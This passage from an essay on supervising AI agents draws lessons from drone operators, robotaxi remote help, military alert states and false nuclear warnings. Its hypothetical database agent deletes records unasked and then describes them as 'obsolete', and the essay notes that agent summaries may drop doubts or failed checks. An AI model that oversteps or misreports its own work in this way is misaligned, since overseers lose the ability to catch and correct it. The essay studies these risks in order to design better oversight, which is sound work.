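If the agent starts deleting from a "tmp" table at ten past two, the colleague knows to pause it at once. In the earlier example, the engineer needed 20 minutes to understand the deletions and decide what to do, while the agent deleted 1,200 records. On most nights the engineer's doubt won't match the fault as it does here, so the note also tells the colleague to pause the agent for any deletion they can't explain.

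The engineer should start the note early in the watch and add each intervention as it happens. The arriving colleague can look at the database, read the note and ask questions. The colleague then restates the goal, the doubts and the conditions for stopping in their own words. After testing the pause control, the colleague writes "I have it", and from then on only they give the agent instructions. Armed forces must also settle who is in charge during a relief in place, when one unit replaces another.

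The half-hour overlap in the earlier staffing estimate leaves about 15 minutes for briefing, then 15 minutes for the engineer to watch the colleague work. Mission control allowed an hour for the overlap. Half an hour is probably enough for a single migration, but a supervisor who takes over several agents will need longer or will have to leave some paused.

### When the agent writes the summary

The agent could draft most of this note in seconds, using a log far too long for the engineer to read. But a mistake in the agent's work could also appear in its account of that work. At half past two, the agent might report that it had "removed 1,200 obsolete temporary records". Everything in that report is correct except the word "obsolete", which makes a disaster look like routine tidying. An incoming supervisor who reads the summary first may then take the falling record count as a sign that the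 clean-up is going well.

Mission control used logs that automatically recorded changes in sensor readings. Patterson and colleagues advised using such logs to supplement a conversation between people but not to replace it, because the logs could not pick out significant changes, unexpected events or urgent priorities. Language models can do much of this, so that objection is weaker now. But an agent's summary of its own work depends on the same interpretation of events that guided its actions, whereas the sensor readings didn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

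A summary can also leave things out. An agent that treats a failed check as unimportant has no reason to mention it, and the next supervisor won't know to ask about it. If training comes to favour confident summaries, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, doubts may be left out first. Having a second model write the summary would help somewhat, but if that model sees only the agent's log, it may repeat the label "obsolete" without checking the records.

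The team should therefore establish the current state of the work from sources the agent doesn't control, such as the database's own counts, the permission system and the list of alerts. The agent can explain its goal and its next steps, which is useful because the supervisor can compare the explanation with the facts. The outgoing supervisor should write down their interventions, doubts and conditions for stopping before reading the agent's version.

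Spot checks can show whether the agent's summary can be trusted, but a few random ones are weak evidence. If 10 percent of the statements in a long summary are false, five random checks have only a 41 percent chance of finding at least one, and 20 checks have an 88 percent chance. A supervisor with time for only five should check statements about irreversible actions. In the database example, the supervisor would open some of the "obsolete" records and look for real customers.

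## How many agents can one person supervise?

People who use agents heavily, such as OpenAI's researchers, often run several at once. A company that pays someone to supervise agents overnight will want that person to cover as many as possible. Robotics researchers studied a similar problem twenty years ago, when armed forces wanted one person to control several unmanned vehicles.

### Neglect time and interaction time

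*Neglect time* is how long an agent runs acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long each intervention takes, including the time the supervisor needs to understand the problem. Suppose that an agent can run for 30 minutes between interventions and that each intervention takes five. The supervisor helps one agent from 9:00 to 9:05, another from 9:05 to 9:10, and so on. At 9:35 they finish with the seventh agent, just as the first needs help again. The number of agents one person can supervise, or the *span*, is therefore:

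span = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7

Roboticists call the number of agents one person can supervise *fan-out*, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits Olsen and Goodrich with proposing the measure in 2003.

Seven is too high for most real work, because the formula assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two may need help at the same time, and one has to wait. The supervisor also needs time to recall what each agent was doing. If that adds three minutes to every intervention, the span falls to 30 ÷ 8 + 1 = 4.75, or four agents. The formula also assumes that the supervisor knows when an agent needs help. The database agent deleted records without asking anyone, so on this schedule it could run for half an hour before the supervisor checked on it.

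### Why a busy supervisor responds slowly

The formula also leaves the supervisor no free time. Seven agents that each need help every 35 minutes make 12 requests an hour, which fill the hour if each takes five minutes.

A simple queue shows what happens when requests come at random times instead. Assume that requests arrive independently of one another and that the supervisor handles them in order. Handling takes five minutes on average, but most requests take less and a few take much longer (an exponential distribution). If S is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy, then a new request finds an average of ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) requests ahead of it. Each of those takes S minutes, and the new request then takes S minutes itself:

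average time from request to completion = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) + S = S ÷ (1 − ρ)

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before help starts | Average time from request to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |
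| 12 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from six requests an hour to ten adds two thirds to the work but triples the delay. At ten requests an hour, the supervisor still has ten free minutes but can't save them for later. If no requests arrive for ten minutes and then three arrive together, the supervisor has fifteen minutes of work, and more requests will probably arrive before it is done. An agent that deletes one record a second until its request is resolved would delete 600 records at the lower rate and 1,800 at the higher one.

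The delays are shorter if agents pause when they ask for help, because a paused agent makes no new requests. If running and handling times vary randomly, with agents running for an average of 30 minutes between requests and each request taking an average of five minutes to handle, seven agents would keep the supervisor busy 81 percent of the time. Each request would take an average of 13 minutes, including the wait and the handling. With five agents, the supervisor would be busy 64 percent of the time and a request would take nine minutes.

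### Experiments with several vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured the delays that the basic formula leaves out. Twelve people, nine of whom had flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew their routes automatically, but unexpected events forced the person to change the plan 7 times in one session and 13 in the other.

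Once someone had selected a drone that needed help, they took an average of 82 seconds to solve the problem. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the person dealt with another drone. The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, came when the person hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. These lapses accounted for 63 percent of all the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Handling requests faster would therefore have removed only a small part of the delay.

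Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the formula:

span = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Using the waiting times from the harder session lowered the predicted span by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much help the software gave. The drop was 36 percent even when the software armed and fired the weapons itself and gave the person 30 seconds to object. Another version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also couldn't separate the time people spent reorienting themselves from the time they spent solving the problem.

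Heavy workload seems to make people slower both to notice trouble and to reach it. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a later experiment with 74 participants, in which vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. The queue in the table assumes that a busy supervisor notices every request at once, so real delays probably rise faster than it predicts. A limit of 70 percent is a reasonable starting point, though it comes from work with simulated vehicles. Supervisors also get bored when they have almost nothing to do.

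The largest span anyone reports depends mostly on how much the person has to do for each vehicle. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared earlier simulator studies:

| The person's job | Most vehicles one person controlled |
|---|---|
| Navigate and run the mission | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
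| Approve or reject the software's plans | 4–5 |
| Set goals or veto actions while the software handles navigation | 8–12 |

In many of these studies, an expert observer judged that the person was coping. When Cummings and her colleagues accounted for missed targets and delays in one combat simulation, performance was best with two to four drones and dropped markedly beyond about five. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes user studies in which Olsen and Wood found little further gain beyond about eight robots, though they too expected the number to depend on the task.

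The jump from five vehicles to eight or more also carries a risk, because people who can only veto an action may stop checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give the example of US Patriot missile crews in the Iraq war, who had about 15 seconds to veto each engagement. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Confusing displays and a lack of training also contributed. Requiring approval doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one experiment, operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and attacked more objects that weren't targets.

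### How robotaxi companies staff remote help

Robotaxi companies let each person support far more vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 human remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Waymo's weekly totals work out to roughly 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour one person is on duty.

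These people give advice when a car requests it, instead of watching the cars. Each request goes to whoever is free, and that person returns to the pool after answering. If the whole fleet were on the road and each person were busy 70 percent of the time, there would be about one minute of human help per car per hour. Each agent in the 30-and-5-minute example needs more than eight minutes an hour.

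Nobody outside the companies can work out a robotaxi's neglect time. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven US companies in February 2026, and all of them refused to disclose how often people step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of staff to vehicles, so the figure of 43 may differ from the ratio it plans with. The companies were more open about where their staff work, how long their shifts last and how long a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote centre:

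| Company | Where remote staff work | Shift | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 9 hours, with an hour's overlap | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (median) |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Texas and California | 7.5 hours of active work | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7.75 hours | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
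| Motional | Nevada | Not disclosed | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | Not disclosed | 200 ms |
| Zoox | United States | Not disclosed | 333 ms at worst |

About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the company's chief safety officer revealed the location under questioning at a Senate hearing. Waymo keeps the more complex work, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States.

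Signal delay is only a small part of the time a car waits, because a person still has to look at the scene and decide. In its letter to Senator Markey (2026), Waymo gives the average time from question to answer as "a matter of seconds" and says the car resolves most questions itself before anyone replies. A quick answer can still be wrong. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

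The companies also rely on a safe default when help is slow. Aurora (2026) requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. This makes a long queue for help less dangerous, as long as the vehicle can find a safe place to stop.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests and a backlog that delayed some answers, although the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

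SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The cars stopped as a safe default, but those that stopped in the wrong place were a hazard. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first. That is hard if each remote assistant sees one car at a time.

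The average number of requests on an ordinary day is a poor guide to how many agents may need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten learning robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The queue calculation has the same weakness because it assumes that requests arrive independently. If one person supervises 20 AI agents and a shared login service fails, all 20 may ask for help in the same minute. If the supervisor handles them one at a time and each takes five minutes, the last agent waits 95 minutes before getting help.

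Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout revealed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiments, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed that remote operation needs to be regulated. Waymo has since introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it wouldn't say when it would have more capacity.

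According to its letter, Zoox also tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A company that runs AI agents could likewise stop starting new ones when its supervisors are busy more than 70 percent of the time. It could also let supervisors apply one decision to many agents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that giving a single command to several robots sharply reduces the interaction time for each. With the failed login service, the supervisor could tell all 20 agents to wait until it is working again, but approving 20 unrelated deletions with one decision would be dangerous.

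### Choosing which agent gets attention

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a person may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, so the system must help decide which agents to scrutinize and when an agent should stop to ask. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that one failure to plan for is oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene. Both are arguments about design rather than measurements, and nobody seems to have tested how many more harmful actions a person misses when supervising ten AI agents instead of two.

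The order in which a supervisor handles requests can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose three are waiting, in order of arrival:

| Request | Handling time | Harm while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Review a finished report | 30 minutes | None |
| Answer a question from a paused agent | 5 minutes | Lost working time |
| Pause an agent that may be deleting the wrong records | 2 minutes | One record a second |

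If the supervisor takes the requests in order, the deletions continue for 37 minutes and destroy 2,220 records. If the supervisor starts with the deletions, the agent destroys 120 records, and the other two requests wait only two minutes longer. A sensible rule is to start with the request that involves the most harm per minute of handling time, with extra weight for irreversible harm.

Such a rule works only on reported problems. In the drone experiment, most of the waiting came from problems nobody had noticed, and an agent that mistakes its deletions for routine tidying won't ask for help. Supervisors should therefore reserve time to check agents that have been quiet. With 12 agents and one ten-minute check an hour, a supervisor could inspect each agent once every 12 hours. If they picked an agent at random every hour, each agent would have about a 30 percent chance of going unchecked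 during a 14-hour run, so it's better to work through the list and check agents with dangerous permissions more often. The checks also take up a sixth of the supervisor's time, which leaves less for requests.

### Do better agents allow wider spans?

Better agents should need help less often, and there is some evidence that they do. Waymo reported that its cars' requests for help per mile had fallen materially, but gave no figures. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) estimated that one person could manage 2.30 robots if they could make their own plans and 1.66 if they couldn't, a gain of less than one robot.

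The gain may be limited because easy problems tend to disappear first. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. The company doesn't say whether the remaining cases take longer, but an agent's last few problems probably take longer to solve than its first.

An invented example shows how much this matters. An agent asks for help every 30 minutes. Nine out of ten requests take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, so the average is five minutes and the span is seven. An upgrade then lets the agent solve all the easy problems by itself. Neglect time rises tenfold, to 300 minutes, but each remaining intervention takes 32 minutes:

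300 ÷ 32 + 1 ≈ 10.4

One person's span rises only from seven agents to ten. It would fall below seven if each intervention took more than 50 minutes, which could easily happen because the supervisor now has five hours of unfamiliar work to catch up on. At the Princeton-based team's pace of 20 minutes per hour of logs, reading all five hours would take 100 minutes and cut the span to four, even if the repair took no time. Most interventions won't need a full reading, so a good log and a short summary of recent decisions could preserve much of the gain.

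Longer interventions also make other agents wait longer. In the simple queue, if a supervisor is busy half the time, a request takes an average of 10 minutes from arrival to completion when each intervention takes five minutes, but 64 minutes when each takes 32. A team that counts only how many agents each person can handle would miss this difference, because the supervisor's workload is the same in both cases. The supervisor should be ready to interrupt a long repair to pause any agent that is doing damage, then return to the repair.

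## How do armed forces keep coverage and respond in time?

Armed forces spend heavily on keeping people and equipment ready at every hour because an air-defence crew can't pause an incoming missile the way a company with too few supervisors can pause some of its agents.

### A relay of aircraft

Suppose that commanders want a drone over a certain road day and night. Each drone has to fly out, fly home and spend time on the ground for fuel and repairs, so several must take turns. *Time on station* is the time a drone spends over the road, and the number of aircraft needed is:

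aircraft = (time on station + transit both ways + turnaround) ÷ time on station, rounded up

Each aircraft spends 14 hours on station, 4 hours in transit and 6 hours in turnaround, so its cycle takes 24 hours. Since 24 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.7, two aircraft are enough for continuous coverage, with four hours a day to spare. If the road is six hours' flight from the base instead of two, each aircraft spends only six of its 18 hours in the air on station, and the patrol needs four aircraft.

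The formula also assumes that nothing breaks down. If each aircraft is fit to fly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, two aircraft are both fit only 64 percent of the time. With three aircraft, at least two are fit 90 percent of the time, and with four, 97 percent. DVIDS, the US military's media service, says one continuous patrol typically uses four Predator drones. During a surge in Iraq, the Air Force kept up 24 patrols with 76 aircraft, or just over three per patrol.

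Supervisors have a kind of transit time too, because they need to catch up before they can watch effectively. If each person works a four-hour watch and spends the first hour working out what the agents are doing, six watches a day provide only 18 hours of effective watching. Each outgoing supervisor has to stay an extra hour to cover the other six.

Such gaps may not show up in official measures of coverage. The US Air Force counts its drone patrols in *combat lines*. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) defines a combat line as near-continuous 24-hour presence over a region, including the time spent flying to and from the target area, so a squadron could fly a full combat line while the road goes unwatched for part of the day.

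### Ten pilots for one patrol

A crew overseas launches the drone, then passes control to a crew in the United States who fly the mission over a satellite link. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes successive shifts working on the same patrol before the mission crew hand the drone back for landing. With eight-hour shifts, an 18-hour flight involves about four transfers of control.

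A continuous post in an office takes five or six people. In 2008 the Air Force settled on ten pilots for each patrol, so each pilot would average 16.8 hours a week at the controls. Ten was probably too few. According to GAO's *Air Force*, the study behind the figure left out some of the crews' tasks, and Air Force officials thought the figure was too low. Commanders, staff and trainers add many more. In 2014 GAO reported that the Air Force needed at least 1,600 pilots for 65 patrols, or about 25 each. U.S. Air Force's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* gives a total of nearly 200 people per patrol across all jobs.

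The Air Force struggled to find enough pilots. The number of patrols grew from one in 2001 to 57 in 2012, and the Air Force kept up partly by extending pilots' assignments and taking instructors away from its training unit to fly missions. Losing instructors reduced its capacity to train new pilots, and it had to stop adding patrols for a while to rebuild. By December 2013 it still had only 85 percent of the pilots it needed.

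The shortage also affected pilots who were already flying. In 2015 GAO found that, on average, only 35 percent of the pilots in seven units had completed training for all their required missions. Seven units can't represent the whole force, but pilots in every focus group said they couldn't train because their units were short of pilots. By March 2016, according to GAO, pilots on loan from conventional aircraft filled 37 percent of drone pilot positions. They would take their experience with them when they left.

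In November 2015 the Air Force set a minimum of ten pilots per patrol. In 2017 it approved a policy under which a squadron would either fly combat missions or train and rest, instead of doing both at once. Carrying out the policy took more people, so the staffing target rose. In August 2015 the Air Force had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded positions. In September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots, 45 percent more, but was still a fifth short of its 1,652 funded positions. For sensor operators, who run the drone's cameras, the shortfall grew from under 10 percent to 28 percent.

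A company that adds agents faster than supervisors will also be tempted to put its best trainers on watch, which fills this month's roster but leaves fewer trained supervisors for next year's.

Coverage can also fail for lack of aircraft, which adding pilots can't fix. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* reports that the fleet of Reapers, the Predator's successor, is about 54 aircraft short of its requirement of 189. The United States lost at least 24 Reapers over Iran in early 2026.

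### How ready is ready enough?

Keeping fighters in the air all day is expensive, so most air forces keep some on the ground in graded *alert states*. The names and times vary between countries, but these are typical:

| Where the crew is | Time to take off | What the crew can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | None | Nothing else |
| Strapped into the cockpit | About 2 minutes | Very little, and not for many hours |
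| Dressed and beside the aircraft | About 5 minutes | Read or talk |
| In a building next to the hangar | About 15 minutes | Eat, or sleep in flying clothes |
| Elsewhere on the base or at home | An hour or more | Other work, or normal sleep |

Planners can work backwards from the threat to choose a state:

time available to take off = threat's travel time − time to identify it and decide − fighter's flying time

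Suppose radar detects a bomber 600 km from a city, and fighters must meet it at least 150 km out. At 15 km a minute, the bomber covers the 450 km in 30 minutes. Identifying it and deciding to launch takes seven minutes, and a fighter needs 7.5 minutes to reach the meeting point. That leaves 15.5 minutes to take off, so a crew on 15-minute alert is just fast enough. If the bomber flies twice as fast, only half a minute remains, and the fighter must already be in the air.

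During the Cold War, the United States kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes because its radars would give about that much warning of Soviet missiles. The crews of land-based nuclear missiles have even less time, so two officers staff each underground launch centre around the clock, traditionally in 24-hour shifts.

Keeping crews on alert shortens only the delay between the order to launch and takeoff. On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over the first airliner at about 8:14 a.m. Civilian controllers reached the military at about 8:38. An officer ordered two fighters to launch at 8:46, just before the airliner hit the World Trade Center, and they were airborne at 8:53. The crews took seven minutes to launch, but the order came about 32 minutes after the hijacking, and even then nobody could tell them where their target was.

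The same method works for the database agent that deletes a record every second. If the company can tolerate losing 600 records, it has ten minutes to pause the agent after the first bad deletion. A check every five minutes may take five minutes to catch the problem, and the alert may take another minute. That leaves the engineer four minutes to log in, understand the problem and act, so fifteen-minute standby is too slow. The agent needs this much attention only while it is deleting, so the company could have someone at the screen for those hours and return to standby afterwards. Armed forces similarly raise the alert state in a crisis and lower it before the crews wear out.

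### Who is in command?

In a *relief in place*, one unit replaces another and takes over its task and area. The troops are vulnerable during the relief because two units are crowded into one position and neither is fully set up to fight. Under US Army doctrine, the incoming leaders visit first to learn the ground. The two commanders then agree on the time or event at which command will pass. Until then, the outgoing commander commands everyone in the area, including any incoming troops.

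In Iraq and Afghanistan, incoming units usually spent some days watching the old unit work, then did the work themselves while the old unit watched. Commanders can also replace a unit one part at a time, which takes longer but keeps experienced people in most of the position. A supervisor handing over twelve agents could also do it in stages, leaving the agents that can delete things or spend money until last, when the colleague is used to the work.

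The captain of a warship is responsible for it at all hours but has to sleep, so an officer of the deck runs the ship during each watch. At sea, control has to pass smoothly from one officer to the next several times a day. The officer who takes over giving steering orders announces aloud that they "have the conn" so that the crew at the helm know whose orders to follow. In port, a command duty officer acts for the captain and the second-in-command when they are away, sometimes for a whole day. Even officers aboard who hold a higher rank can't overrule the duty officer in that role.

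The captain limits this delegated authority with *standing orders*, which say what the officer on watch may do alone and when to wake the captain. Typical reasons include another ship that will pass too close, fog, a steering fault and doubt about any of these. The orders work only if people follow them under pressure. The Navy's investigation of the 2017 collision of the destroyer *Fitzgerald* found that the officer of the deck hadn't called the captain about nearby ships, although the standing orders required it. Software could have called the captain automatically when another ship came closer than the limit.

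Standing orders for the agents' night supervisor might read:

- You may pause any agent without asking anyone.
- You may restart it once you have written down why you paused it and what has changed.
- Call the agent's owner before you restore data or give the agent new permissions.
- If the owner doesn't answer within ten minutes, leave the agent paused.

These orders are designed to make it easier to stop an agent than to restart it. Nuclear forces apply the same principle much more strictly, since one officer can prevent a launch centre from firing but no officer there can fire alone.

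### Three false warnings

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half as long. Officers who receive a warning have only a few minutes to judge whether it's real.

On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario reached the live North American air defence system, and screens at its headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and found that none had detected a launch. The military later built a separate facility for such tests. A team that plants false errors to test its supervisors likewise needs someone who can tell a planted error from a real one within seconds.

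On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts showed two incoming missiles, then 220, and the figures kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers made little sense and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no missiles. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar had been putting twos into messages where the missile count should have been zero.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, but had no power to launch anything himself. He told them it was false, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. The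 system had misclassified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

A simple calculation shows why the officers were right to want a second source. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million. A warning system always detects a real attack, but it also raises a false alarm one night in a thousand. When it sounds:

P(attack) = 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

If a second, independent system with the same error rate also sounds an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 50 percent. If the second system could have detected an attack and stays silent, the first alarm must be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, a single alarm is enough to raise it to 50 percent. Petrov's alarm came at a very tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. Ground radar could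 not immediately confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles would take several minutes to rise above its horizon.

The second source has to be independent. In 1979 several command posts showed the same false attack because they all drew on the same bad data. An agent's summary of its own log is not an independent source either.

These three nights do not show that people under pressure usually judge well. The same scepticism might lead an officer to dismiss a true warning, but no real missile attack has tested this. People have also mistaken a harmless aircraft for an attacker. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. Investigators blamed stress and the crew's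 expectation of an attack.

The American crews in 1979 and 1980 also had steps they could take before they were sure an attack was real. Starting a bomber's engines gains time and is easy to reverse. Bombers that took off on a warning would turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on, which is a safe default. Such steps still carry a risk, since an enemy who sees bombers take off may think an attack has begun.

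### Patriot

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles, and sometimes has only seconds to do so. Its radar tracks an object, and its software classifies it by features such as speed, height, path and whether it returns a friendly identification signal. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless the crew stops it.

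The first of Patriot's friendly-fire losses in the 2003 Iraq war came on 23 March, when a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The software had classified the descending jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found several causes:

- The software's criteria for that kind of missile were too broad.
- The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working.
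- The battery was operating alone because some of its communications equipment hadn't arrived, so it couldn't easily check with other units.
- The crew had trained to recognise threats in general, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the 15 seconds usually quoted for Patriot vetoes, but they had almost no information except the system's own classification.

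Ten days later a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to later accounts, a commander had told the crew to make their launchers ready, without meaning for them to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A supervisor could cause a similar surprise by restoring an agent's access while its old instructions are still active.

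The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the losses in a 2005 report. It criticised the identification equipment, the lack of a shared picture of the air, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It also pointed to the scale of the war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If it made a fatal mistake once in a million times, two or three losses would be no surprise. Similarly, a few serious mistakes would be no surprise from an agent that takes a million actions a month, even if its error rate looks very low in testing.

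Turning off the automatic mode carries a risk, because crews also had to stop real ballistic missiles, and Patriot units successfully engaged nine of them. The board recommended more operator control, which seems right for that war, since Iraq launched few missiles at a time and the crews were operating in a way meant for much heavier attacks. A person can examine each object when they arrive one at a time, but if thirty arrive together, requiring approval for each may let some through.

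### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever such weapons use force.

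A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, so a person need not approve each shot. On the day of the 2023 release, Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more instructions. Operators need clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and the armed services must certify that the operators have had the right training.

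Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles, not at people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify. The supervising operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The exemption makes sense because such weapons have a narrow task and slow approval of each shot could be fatal. But it also covers the cases in which the operator has the least time to stop an engagement.

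The directive sets no limit on how long an operator may watch or how many weapons one operator may supervise. It also doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover many software agents that armed forces might use for planning.

A new version of the directive is overdue. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. As of early December, no update appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, since people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and fully autonomous weapons. That confusion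 can affect how many people a force puts on watch, because an operator who must choose each target has a different job from one who may only veto.

Military planning is moving towards having people veto AI actions instead of initiating them. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. A person now initiates actions, but the doctrine's new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

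More human monitoring requires people to do it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage it. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, at ten of more than 300. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions and was unlikely to fill the rest.

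### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter standard, which they call *meaningful human control*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that countries in international talks haven't agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution to continue work on the subject, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

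The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of other autonomous weapons, so that a person can supervise them and step in in time. Britain says weapons need "context-appropriate human involvement". China has supported a ban but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One of its criteria, for example, is that nobody can switch the weapon off. American diplomats have resisted the word "control" and prefer "judgment", arguing that a person can make a sound decision to use a weapon without steering it afterwards.

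Critics reply that a commander could then satisfy the rule by switching on a weapon hours before it strikes. Defenders say that armed forces have always used weapons that nobody can call back, such as artillery shells. The disagreement depends on how much can change between the decision and the strike. A shell lands within a minute or two, and the officer who fired it knew roughly what was there. A weapon that searches an area for six hours may find a school bus that wasn't on the road when the officer approved the mission. Limits on time and area therefore provide much of the protection that both sides want from human supervision. Similar limits would help with agents. An agent allowed to delete records from one table for the next hour is far less likely to meet a situation its supervisor didn't foresee than one allowed to finish the migration by morning.

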